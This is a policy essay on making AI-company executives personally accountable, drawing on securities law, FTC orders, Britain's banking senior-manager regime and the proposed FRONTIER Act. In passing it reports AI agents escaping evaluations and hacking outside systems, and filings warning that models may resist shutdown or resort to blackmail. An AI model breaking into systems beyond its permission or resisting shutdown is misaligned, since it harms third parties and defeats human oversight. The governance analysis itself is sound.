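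Factual claims are riskier. Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei admitted the company could have handled this better. No public evidence suggests that anyone meant to mislead. But an executive of a listed developer who gave investors a similar account while holding evidence against it would be in much the same position as Muilenburg.

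On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement accusing Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win investors' confidence while retreating from its commitments. The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. A plaintiff in a securities case would allege roughly the same thing. Anthropic has a strong answer to part of the accusation, because it published the February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy nine months before it sold the shares.

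Anthropic's risk warnings also help it defend against investors' claims. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that the warnings take up nearly a third of the 335-page filing and include the possibility that models resist shutdown or resort to blackmail. An investor who had read them would struggle to claim surprise. Securities law requires a company to describe a danger honestly, but allows it to keep running the risk if it does.

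OpenAI filed preliminary listing papers in June 2026 but has delayed its plans, so Sam Altman does not yet sign these certifications.

### Orders against Facebook and Drizly

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. It can also pursue an executive who took part in the practice or had the power to control it. It generally cannot fine a company for a first offence, but it can obtain an order and impose heavy penalties on anyone who breaks it.

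Facebook broke one. It had promised in 2012 to stop misleading users about their privacy, and in 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty and a new order that reorganised how the company made decisions about personal data:

- An independent committee of the board oversees privacy, and only a supermajority of directors can remove its members.
- Compliance officers run the privacy programme. The committee must approve them, and only the committee can remove them, so Zuckerberg cannot dismiss an officer who annoys him.
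- Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify to the FTC every quarter that the programme meets the order, and once a year that the whole company complies. A false certification can bring civil and criminal penalties on the person who signed it.

Anthropic's policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer nothing like the second protection, and no developer's published framework gives the third. The order therefore comes closer than anything else in American technology regulation to what a safety officer would need. The FTC obtained it only after a scandal and a broken promise. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it did not hold Zuckerberg responsible for what had already happened.

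In January 2023 the FTC finalised an order against both Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. Drizly had lost the personal data of about 2.5 million customers in 2020, two years after an earlier incident exposed weaknesses in its security. According to the FTC, Rellas had hired senior people for other functions but nobody to run security. If he later runs or helps lead another business that holds data on more than 25,000 people, in a role the order covers, he must make sure that it has a proper security programme.

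Rellas paid no fine, and the FTC did not ban him from any industry. The order is mild by British standards, but unlike dismissal, it addresses the risk that a careless executive could move to a competitor and repeat the mistake.

### The FTC inquiry into AI developers

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the agency is also looking at METR, which could make other evaluators more cautious about what they write down.

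In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company published its plans to go public. People at other AI companies received similar demands. By 4 November the FTC had not announced formal action against either company or dates for the testimony, according to *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026).

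FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers who instruct agents in security tests should be liable if the tests lead to hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. He also thinks, based on the logs, that the systems were following instructions rather than acting on their own. If he is right, the FTC will want to know who gave the instructions and who approved them.

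Consumer law fits these cases poorly, though. Hugging Face and the Australian government are not consumers in the ordinary sense, and an agent that breaks into their systems has not deceived a customer. The FTC would have an easier case if a company had advertised safeguards it did not have. It could also argue that weak controls are unfair to users, as it has done with companies that failed to protect personal data, but a court might not accept the comparison.

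People may also suspect that the inquiry is politically motivated. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and earlier this year the government labelled it a risk to the defence supply chain after a dispute over military uses of its models. The demand for testimony may be justified, but outsiders cannot tell yet.

States can also take legal action. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. They allege that ChatGPT harms minors, according to Infobae.

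### Who can sue, and when

The European Union's AI Act also lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine only the company, not its chief executive.

| Route | Who can act | Harm it covers | Before or after the damage | What an individual risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
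| Duty of oversight | Shareholders, for the company | The company's losses | After | Damages, which insurers often pay |
| Public benefit duty | Shareholders with 2%, or $2 million of listed shares | Failure to balance the three interests | Either, in principle | Usually a court order |
| Conditions on OpenAI | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Betrayal of the charitable mission | Before, if the committee halts a release | Little, unless a charity director breaches a duty |
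| Securities law | Investors, the SEC and prosecutors | Investors' losses from false statements | Mostly after; the SEC reviews documents before a sale | Damages, penalties, a bar or prison |
| Consumer law | FTC; states under their own laws | Unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers | After; an order then works in advance | A personal order, and penalties for breaking it |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of the Act | Either | Nothing |

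Suppose a criminal uses Northgate's newest model to shut down a hospital network, and Marsh had approved the release after skimming a worrying test report. The hospital can sue Northgate for negligence and could try to sue Marsh, but it can't sue under the Delaware duties. Shareholders can sue under them only if the company lost money and Marsh acted in bad faith, and skimming a report is careless at worst. The SEC has no case unless somebody misled investors, and the FTC's case would be uncertain. If the chief executive had wrongly told investors that the model passed every test, he could face penalties and a bar from running a listed company, so he would be in more legal danger than Marsh.

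## What banking shows about the effect of personal accountability

Most of the legal duties on American AI executives apply only after harm has occurred. Britain's regime for senior bankers, now ten years old, is meant to make managers behave better beforehand. Nearly everyone who works under it thinks it has improved behaviour, but hardly anyone has measured the effect.

### What bankers told the regulators

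The fullest assessment is the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Early that year the PRA sent a questionnaire to 140 banks and insurers of different sizes, and 120 replied. One part was for the senior manager responsible for the regime at each firm, and the other for the staff who ran it day to day. Of the senior managers, 94% thought the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better, and 96% of the staff teams agreed. Fewer senior managers, 83%, reported an improvement in their own work and that of their immediate colleagues, while 14% reported no change.

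A sample of 120 well-chosen firms is enough to tell near-unanimity from an even split, so it matters little that, as Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, this was less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 firms that the PRA regulates. The missing replies can't explain the result either. If all 20 firms that didn't reply thought the regime had no effect, about 81% of the full sample would still have been positive.

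The bigger problem is that the PRA, which approves these managers and can ban them, was asking the questions. Few would be comfortable telling it that one of its main reforms had failed. The PRA itself advised some caution about a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates. Everyone Reid interviewed asked to remain anonymous because the subject was sensitive.

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed senior managers with the law firm Ashurst three years after the regime began, according to its *SMCR*. The 60 managers who took part, at 25 banks, reported a real change in culture and more caution about risk, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. The FCA interviewed 45 people at 15 banking firms for its own review, according to Behavox's *FCA Releases SM&CR Banking Stocktake Report* (2019). Hickman and Brener's *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime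 in UK practice and global context* also relies on interviews with people who had put the regime into practice or were subject to it. When the regulators reviewed the regime in 2023, most respondents again thought it effective but wanted less administration, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026).

All this evidence comes from people inside the system, but some of their answers deserve more trust than others. In the PRA survey, 94% of firms said that the regime had improved handovers between managers, and 71% thought their culture had improved. Firms are less likely to be mistaken about handovers than about culture, because a new manager either receives a proper file from her predecessor or doesn't.

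The Certification Regime, under which firms check staff below the senior managers every year, gives reason not to take firms' stated approval at face value. In 2020, 86% of firms told the PRA that the regime was mostly or always an effective way to improve behaviour. Five years later, the Treasury asked whether to remove it from legislation, and a significant majority of respondents agreed. They said there was no clear evidence that it improved accountability, and several said the certificate had become a formality. The respondents and questions were different, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but firms seem to have judged the regime much more favourably when a regulator asked whether it worked than when the Treasury asked whether to remove it.

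### What anyone has measured

According to *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, the regime rests partly on the idea that making senior managers accountable improves the "tone from the top" and, through it, a bank's culture. If so, more junior employees should notice a difference, and some evidence suggests that they did. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees each year whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Employees had less reason than their managers to give flattering answers, but the population surveyed grew during those years, and there was no comparison group of employees outside the regime.

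Pay records are firmer evidence and less encouraging. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported cutting the bonus of someone responsible after nearly 400 serious events. But separate rules on bankers' pay were already in force, and the PRA could not confirm that the new regime had any additional effect.

Firms' reports of broken conduct rules are harder to interpret. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers, who held about 7,850 approved posts. Either senior managers behaved extremely well or firms were reluctant to discipline them. The PRA called the number modest and planned to remind firms of their duty to report.

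A stronger study would compare misconduct, losses or risk-taking at firms inside and outside the regime, before and after it began. It is hard to find a published study that does this for Britain. All British banks joined on the same day, so a researcher would need another comparison group, such as banks in the European Union or British investment firms, which joined almost four years later. But Britain voted to leave the EU three months after the regime began, and investment firms take different risks from banks. The lack of a measured effect is therefore not good evidence that the regime had none.

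The surveys were done when there had been few punishments under the regime. By September 2020 the FCA had opened only 34 investigations and imposed one fine, according to Money Age's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020). If managers really were behaving better by then, it was not because they had seen many others punished. They may have feared being the first, although the PRA noticed that the early nervousness had faded.

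Everyday supervision is a more likely cause. After important meetings, the PRA increasingly wrote to firms to ask which senior manager was responsible for fixing a particular risk. In a 2019 internal survey, about 70% of its supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. They were also judging their own employer's policy, but they could see whether a manager who had accepted a task in writing then did it.

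### Why Britain is loosening the rules

According to HM Treasury, Chancellor Rachel Reeves said in November 2024 that the regime had played a key role in raising standards but imposed administrative costs and friction. In July 2025 the government, the FCA and the PRA set out to halve the burden as part of a strategy for economic growth. The Treasury argues that Parliament wrote detailed requirements into law when confidence in the regulators was low, and that a decade of experience has shown that several of them bring no additional benefit.

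The regulators made the first changes in April 2026, using powers they already had. In October they proposed larger ones that depend on a bill now before Parliament:

| Part of the regime | Before April 2026 | Since the April 2026 reforms | Proposed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of senior managers | Regulator approves first | No change | Firm only notifies the regulator for some posts |
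| Revised statements of responsibilities | Firm sends each revision as it happens | Firm has up to six months | Firm keeps them up to date but stops sending them |
| Temporary cover without approval | 12 weeks to obtain approval | 12 weeks to apply | 18 weeks to apply |
| Certification of other staff | Firm certifies them every year | About 15% fewer roles | Abolished |
| "Other overall responsibility" function | Catch-all post | Narrower guidance | Abolished, at least at firms that only the FCA regulates |

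The regulators think that firms have overused the catch-all post and so created too many senior managers, according to the National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026). Without the post, firms would have to give its responsibilities to other senior managers. But Carlos Abarca held this post at TSB, and removing it would give the regulator one less way to notice a risky activity that nobody with a more familiar title is running.

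The second change in the table is also a loss. If firms stop sending revisions, the regulator will hold an out-of-date copy and may have to ask for the current one after something has gone wrong. The firm would still have written the document in advance, but outsiders would find it harder to tell when it was written.

Not all of the government's planned changes relax the regime. In the regime's first four and a half years, the PRA granted only 24 time-limited approvals and no conditional ones, partly because it had to publish a formal decision each time, which put candidates off. The government intends to let firms apply for such approvals without that publicity, which would make it easier for a regulator to approve someone with a gap in their experience.

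The regulators want to publish the final rules by 30 June 2027 and bring them in about six months later, according to the Legal 500. They accept that some of the changes may increase risk. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports the FCA's estimate that the regime costs firms £434.5 million a year and that the proposals would cut this by about 53%. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) puts the saving at £229.9 million a year. The regulators expect firms to save about £2 billion over ten years.

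The government chose its 50% target in July 2025, and the FCA was still collecting evidence on the baseline cost the following April. There is no matching estimate of what the regime is worth, understandably, since it is hard to put a price on a bank failure that didn't happen. But a review that compares costs in pounds with benefits measured mostly by survey answers will tend to favour cutting.

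### Four complaints

Certification accounts for £133 million of the expected saving, or about £960 a year for each of the 139,000 certified people. Firms with many certified staff described thousands of repeated assessments that added little. A minority defended certification because it makes people below the top feel accountable, and worried that standards would slip in smaller firms. The complaint about paperwork is well supported, but it is mainly about checking a very large number of less senior people, and few firms want to stop naming the senior ones.

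*Defensive caution.* Half the firms in the PRA survey thought the regime had made the industry more risk-averse, and some blamed unclear expectations about what managers should document. Others thought the same pressure had improved decisions, and the regime was presumably meant to make bankers somewhat more cautious after the 2008 crisis.

Reluctance to take the jobs seems to be a smaller problem than people feared. In the PRA survey, 83% of firms said the regime had not made it hard to fill senior posts. The others mentioned difficulty filling the posts of head of operations and chief risk officer, which carry very broad responsibilities, and a few thought that fewer people wanted to be non-executive directors. Some people the PRA consulted found it hard to recruit from certain fields outside finance, such as information technology and digital services, partly because those skills were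 in high demand. The PRA thought that candidates' unfamiliarity with the regime might also play a part. Several firms later told the Treasury that the regime deterred candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. The PRA had no figures on people who never applied, so its findings could miss some of the effect.

Rare enforcement is the best documented of the four complaints, since the regulators' own figures support it. It weakens the claim that the regime makes punishment likely more than the claim that the regime helps supervisors get things done.

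### What carries over to AI developers

Clear responsibilities and better handovers should carry over well to AI developers. They depend on a company writing things down, and a developer that changes its safety officer in the middle of a dangerous project needs a good handover at least as much as a bank does. The evidence for these benefits is self-reported, but it doesn't have to be very strong because the benefits are easy to obtain.

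The complaint about paperwork mostly doesn't apply to AI developers. Britain's total cost is high because the regime covers nearly 50,000 firms, at an average of about £9,000 each. A frontier developer that certified 3,000 engineers at the British cost per person would spend less than £3 million a year, a tiny fraction of what it spends on training models. Certification might still waste the engineers' time, but the developer could afford it.

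Recruitment could be harder for AI developers than for banks. Some people in British finance reported trouble recruiting from technology, where developers would usually find their safety officers. If the rules covered every developer in a country, a candidate could not avoid them by joining a domestic competitor, but she could still go abroad. That worry has already affected British policy. In 2023 Parliament allowed the regime to be extended to stock exchanges and clearing houses, the firms that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, but the government has decided not to do so for now. Opponents had argued that other countries impose nothing similar, that recruitment would suffer, and that these firms have little reason to take risks. AI developers could make the first two arguments but not the third.

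It is much less clear that supervision would work in AI as it has in banking. A PRA supervisor who asks which manager will fix a problem can roughly judge the answer, using decades of rules and comparisons with many similar banks, and she later checks whether the problem was fixed. An AI regulator would start with unsettled technical standards and a handful of companies that might all be making the same mistake. Outside evaluators such as METR have some of the necessary access, but they cannot require a company to make a named executive responsible for fixing a problem. If supervision produced most of the benefit in banking, copying the statements and approvals without the supervisors would probably achieve little.

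The British studies also offer little guidance on founders. The PRA's evaluation covered banks and insurers, which are mostly run by professional managers. It left out firms that only the FCA regulates, including small firms run by their owners. Bank executives worry about what the regulator thinks of them because it can affect their next appointment, a concern that a founder with billions in shares and control of the votes may never have.

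Britain has struggled to measure the effect of its regime across thousands of firms, and measuring the effect across ten AI developers would be close to impossible. Suppose each developer has a 20% chance of a serious incident in any year, and a new regime halves it to 10%. The expected number of incidents falls from two a year to one. But even if the regime had no effect, luck alone would produce one incident or none in more than a third of years. With 1,500 banks and the same probabilities, the expected number would fall from 300 a year to 150, which is too large a drop to be chance. An AI regulator would have to judge its regime by smaller and more frequent events, such as how quickly warnings reach an executive or how often a safety officer delays a training run.

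Banking regulators can also learn from failures after they happen, because money can repair much of the harm. It did so after 2008, though the rescues were enormously expensive, and TSB could compensate its customers for its failed migration. If someone steals and copies the weights of a dangerous model, no compensation can get them back. Fining the responsible manager for harms like that comes too late for the victims, so personal accountability needs to make her more careful in advance. The British evidence that it does this is encouraging, but most of it consists of managers' accounts of their own behaviour.

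## What a senior manager regime for frontier AI would need

Britain's senior manager regime followed a banking collapse and a parliamentary commission, and it required an Act of Parliament. Rosenbacke and colleagues think an AI developer could begin next week by writing down who is making each important decision before anyone acts on it. Their plan is unusually specific about what a named person should do, though they do not propose copying the British system.

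### A record of each decision

The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether the company could still stop or reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. It would cover decisions made long before a release, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to treat as minor.

Suppose Northgate's cyber tests go wrong in the way OpenAI's did. Helen Marsh's record of restarting them might read:

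> **Restart of cyber evaluations, 7 July 2027.** Helen Marsh approved the restart for one week, with no internet access, on the evidence of the security team's 5 July report on how agents took control of a shared service. A test engineer objected that the agents could escape again by the same route. Staff can stop every agent within five minutes, but cannot undo anything an agent does on another company's systems. Marsh will add the outcome to this record by 14 July.

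Outsiders still can't tell who approved OpenAI's own restart in July 2026. A record like this would show who did. It would also make the engineer harder to ignore, because Marsh would have to write his objection directly above her decision. An independent supervisor would read the whole record. The public would see a summary with Marsh's name, whether anyone had objected, and what happened. The supervisor would keep the engineer's name confidential.

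A company could still fill in the challenge afterwards, or record hundreds of trivial decisions. So the proposal also calls for a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a power to stop that someone has either used or tested under observation. Rosenbacke and colleagues call an untested power "a claim, not a fact", and would accept an honest admission that the company has never stopped anything. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in companies adopting it. The idea is still sensible, and a developer could test it cheaply on one project.

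### An outside supervisor and two clocks

Records alone cannot stop a laboratory's work. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want an independent team inside each laboratory, with the same access as employees. The team could halt training runs above a set amount of computing power, the release of models above a set level of ability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. All the laboratories would pay into a common fund, so that none of them paid its own supervisor directly.

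The regime has to give the supervisor powers it will actually use. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Each developer would also publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose Northgate finishes a model every three months and its only review team needs four months for each. After two years, Northgate will have built eight models and checked six. Northgate could keep up by hiring a second team, even if each check still took longer than each build. But a growing backlog would mean that Marsh was approving new models before anyone had understood the problems in the old ones.

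The proposal has three steps. Publication comes first because a developer can do it alone. Next, a contract would give the outside supervisor the power to stop the developer's activities. The New York clearing house set a precedent before the United States had a central bank, when it examined its member banks and suspended or expelled those that failed. But a developer can leave a contract when a stop becomes expensive, which is when the contract matters. The last step is therefore a law with licences, compulsory reports and sanctions.

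### Others who want named people

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that federal law require each developer, from the start, to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its safety framework. Government examiners, working like the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at the largest banks, would check whether the company followed that framework. But the proposed penalties are for developers, and the plan does not describe what would happen to an officer who did the job badly.

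The physicist Anthony Aguirre puts more weight on liability. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) calls for strict liability, meaning responsibility without proof of carelessness, for "those developing" AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. That phrase could cover executives as well as companies. Strict liability for individuals would be much harsher than the British test, since a manager who took every reasonable step would still be liable. Few sensible people would then agree to be safety officers, and those who did might be the ones with the least to lose.

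It is hard to find a proposal to extend the Senior Managers Regime to AI developers. The nearest British law for technology companies is the Online Safety Act 2023. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, demands information from a company, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company then commits certain offences, such as ignoring the demand, the manager also commits a crime if she failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent them. The duty is narrow, but it applies to American companies with British users and does not require Ofcom to approve the manager in advance.

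### Seven options

| Option | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published roles and decision records | Outsiders know whom to ask and whether anyone objected | The company can stop publishing |
| Contract with a supervisor | Someone outside can order a stop | The company can withdraw |
| Notification to a regulator | The regulator knows who holds the job | It cannot object to the person |
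| Signed certification | The signer has a personal reason to check the facts | It covers only what the statement covers |
| Reasonable steps duty | A careless manager is liable even if she was honest | It needs rules that a company can break |
| Prior approval | The regulator can refuse a candidate or a badly designed post | It can be slow, and can look like an endorsement of the company |
| Fines and bans | The employer cannot cancel the punishment | They usually follow a failure |

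The order reflects strength only roughly. A contract with a real power to stop would affect Northgate's decisions more than a legal duty to give a regulator Marsh's name, but the legal duty would bind even a company that would never sign such a contract.

A government also doesn't have to adopt the options in this order. It could let regulators ban executives without approving them first, as American courts can already bar people from running listed companies. That would probably be a better start than approval, which needs permanent staff to assess candidates and produces few refusals in Britain. Notification should come early in any version, because it costs almost nothing and the regulator needs the name for everything else.

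### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed plan for a federal regulator in the United States is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in July 2026, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, keep a public register of developers and receive reports of serious incidents, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

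The duties grow with the size of the developer:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Under Secretary and undergo an independent audit every year.
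- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period would also hire a government-licensed verifier to assess its safety work continuously.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a wilful breach would be a crime. A prosecutor might be able to charge an executive with that crime, but the rest of the bill does little to make executives answerable.

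The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, requires a developer that registers to name three points of contact, the first of whom is "responsible for receiving inquiries", a job a junior lawyer could do. The verifier's lead partner must sign every assessment and certify that it is accurate, that the firm was qualified to make it and that it has no conflict of interest. The developer then has 30 days to report to the Under Secretary on the findings, but the bill does not list an executive's signature among the report's required contents, so nobody at the company would have to put their name to it.

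Congress could fix this in a few lines by requiring that the first contact be the executive with overall responsibility for safety, and that this executive sign the reply. The Under Secretary might be able to require the signature without a change to the bill, since it lets her require additional information by regulation.

A broader personal duty would be much harder to write. Under the bill, a model is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and Marsh could not calculate that for any model now in use. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticized another federal proposal for using the term "severe risk" in its liability provisions without defining it. It would be fairer to hold Marsh to steps within her control, such as giving the verifier access, answering its findings on time and reporting incidents.

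The bill may change a good deal. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. The original would have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. A state that wanted to require approval of safety officers would probably have had to argue in court that approval was none of these. Such a requirement would have a much better chance of surviving under the outline.

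### Choosing the regulator

When Governor Hochul announced the RAISE Act in December 2025, she said it would create an oversight office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office's announced job is to assess large AI developers and report every year, and it has no power to approve or ban their executives. But the department's cybersecurity rules already require a financial firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer to sign either a certificate of compliance or an admission of where the firm fell short each year. New York could base a similar requirement for AI developers on this rule.

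The US Commerce Department would have national reach and already contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works on testing. But the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, which makes political interference in approvals more likely. If Commerce is given power over individuals, the Under Secretary should have a fixed term, and those individuals should have a right of appeal modeled on the British one.

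Other bills would choose other departments. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Energy Department run a testing programme, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that companies offer to others. It would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test of an unreleased model. Neither department has much experience judging whether executives are fit for their jobs.

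The European Commission's AI Office already receives developers' unredacted safety frameworks and supervises far more developers than any one national regulator could, so it would be a natural place to file statements of responsibilities. But the EU's AI Act gives the Commission no power to punish AI executives, so a full regime would need new legislation from the Parliament and the member states.

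Britain has the most relevant experience but lacks the powers to apply it to AI developers. The FCA and the PRA know how to vet and punish managers, but their remit is finance. The AI Security Institute, a government body, has the technical knowledge but can only test models with developers' agreement. A new British regulator could borrow staff from all three.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that one central regulator is unlikely to adapt quickly enough. He would let developers opt in to oversight by competing private bodies, authorised by the government, in exchange for protection from lawsuits when customers misuse their models. These bodies could check a safety officer's record and independence, but Ball's safeguards would have to stop a developer from switching to another body because it disliked the first one's view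 of its officer. His argument that regulators should oversee the whole firm and not each model is stronger, because models change every few weeks, while a firm's senior posts change slowly enough to track.

### Staff and distance

Whichever body runs the regime will need people who understand the technology, and developers pay them far more than governments do. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. Money is less of an obstacle than the pay gap suggests. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) describes a House bill that would give the Commerce centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. If half of that paid for staff at $400,000 each, it would employ 125 people, and vetting fifty safety executives would occupy only a few of them.

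Managers who work abroad are harder to regulate. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British regulator could interview its leaders in person, but the people who decide on training at OpenAI and Anthropic work mostly in California. A foreign regulator can't easily collect a fine from them. But it can make approval of a company's senior managers a condition of selling in its market, which gives the company a reason to cooperate.

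A foreign AI developer may nominate a local director who has no influence over its models. The EU's AI Act requires developers from outside the Union to appoint a representative there, whose job is mostly to keep documents and answer the AI Office. A regulator should ask whether the nominee can stop a training run in California, and reject anyone who can't. British financial rules offer one solution. A senior person at a foreign parent company may need approval if she has significant influence over how the British firm is run.

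A senior manager regime does not reach a developer that stays out of the regulator's market. Someone in London can still download a model from a Chinese laboratory that has no British office, no British customers and no reason to answer the regulator. A government has to rely on other tools for those models, such as controls on advanced chips.

### What the companies and the White House want

Dario Amodei has moved some way towards supporting binding rules. In the essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed, but his proposals put no personal duties on executives.

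OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act. In September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed mandatory outside audits, the first time the company had backed a federal mandate of that kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Such audits would be a relatively small burden for OpenAI, which has already given several outside evaluators access.

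The White House wants few AI rules, set nationally. According to Broadband Breakfast, President Trump set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, and his administration published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026. Its main achievement with the companies since then is the voluntary Accord. ARI claims that the administration is nevertheless "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, developers already face a kind of approval regime without published tests or a right of appeal, and some might prefer a regime that has both.

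The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats both houses of Congress from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to hold hearings and pass bills in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill and everyone voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. On these counts, those votes would have to include at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

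Obernolte hopes to pass the House bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti. But Trahan may go ahead without him, as he had not agreed to her changes by the start of December. A federal regime that vets AI executives therefore looks unlikely before 2029. A compromise could include a requirement to name an officer or have one sign a report, because either would burden companies so little.

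States may be quicker. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to bring back a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. He objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### One officer cannot slow a race

Suppose two competing AI developers, Northgate and Southmere, are each about to release a model, and proper testing would take six more weeks. If only Northgate waits, it loses $900 million of business to Southmere. If both wait, each loses $100 million. Releasing without the tests carries a 2% chance of an accident that would cost Northgate $20 billion, an expected loss of $400 million.

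Waiting alone costs Northgate $500 million more than it saves, so Marsh will struggle to convince the board, however brave she is. If Southmere has to wait too, the delay saves Northgate $300 million, and she can convince them easily. Northgate can't get that result by adopting a policy on its own, but a law can produce it if the tests are mandatory and the responsible executive at each company faces a ban for skipping them. Marsh could then tell her board that her counterpart at Southmere would be risking her own career by rushing.

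This works only for steps that the law requires, and only against competitors the law covers. If every developer finished its six weeks of tests and then trained something far more powerful, each officer would have done her job and the race would continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that limits on pace would put whoever adopted them first at a disadvantage, and suggest that the limits take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed. Amodei thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might overtake the countries that paused. The officers could make the race less reckless, but limiting its speed would require agreement between governments.

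### Other objections

Company liability and independent audits might do more good than personal accountability. Companies can pay victims, which executives mostly cannot, and auditors find faults that an officer might miss or hide. If a government could adopt only one of these measures, it should probably choose audits, because without them a regulator would seldom learn what the officer had ignored.

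But audits need someone to act on them, and the penalties in the FRONTIER Act are small for a rich company. If Northgate had revenue of $20 billion a year, it would earn the ordinary maximum daily penalty of $1 million in less than half an hour. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits after a catastrophe, unless somebody can prove wilful misconduct. ARI thinks verifiers should lose this protection once the system depends mainly on their work. With fines this small and verifiers largely protected, a named executive who faces personal consequences would be a useful and inexpensive addition.

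A regime can punish missed steps before anyone is hurt, rather than only after a catastrophe, when it is too late. Marsh could be fined for refusing the verifier access, reporting an escape four weeks late, or restarting a test without answering a written objection, even if no harm followed. Regulators will be tempted to neglect such cases because they are less exciting than disasters, so the law should require regulators to publish how many they bring.

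Approval could also protect the largest developers from competition. They can afford lawyers, their former employees will probably sit on the regulator's interview panels, and a start-up may wait weeks for permission to hire its first safety chief. A threshold based on size removes most of the problem. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, described its targets as a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A developer that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years can afford the expense of five applications.

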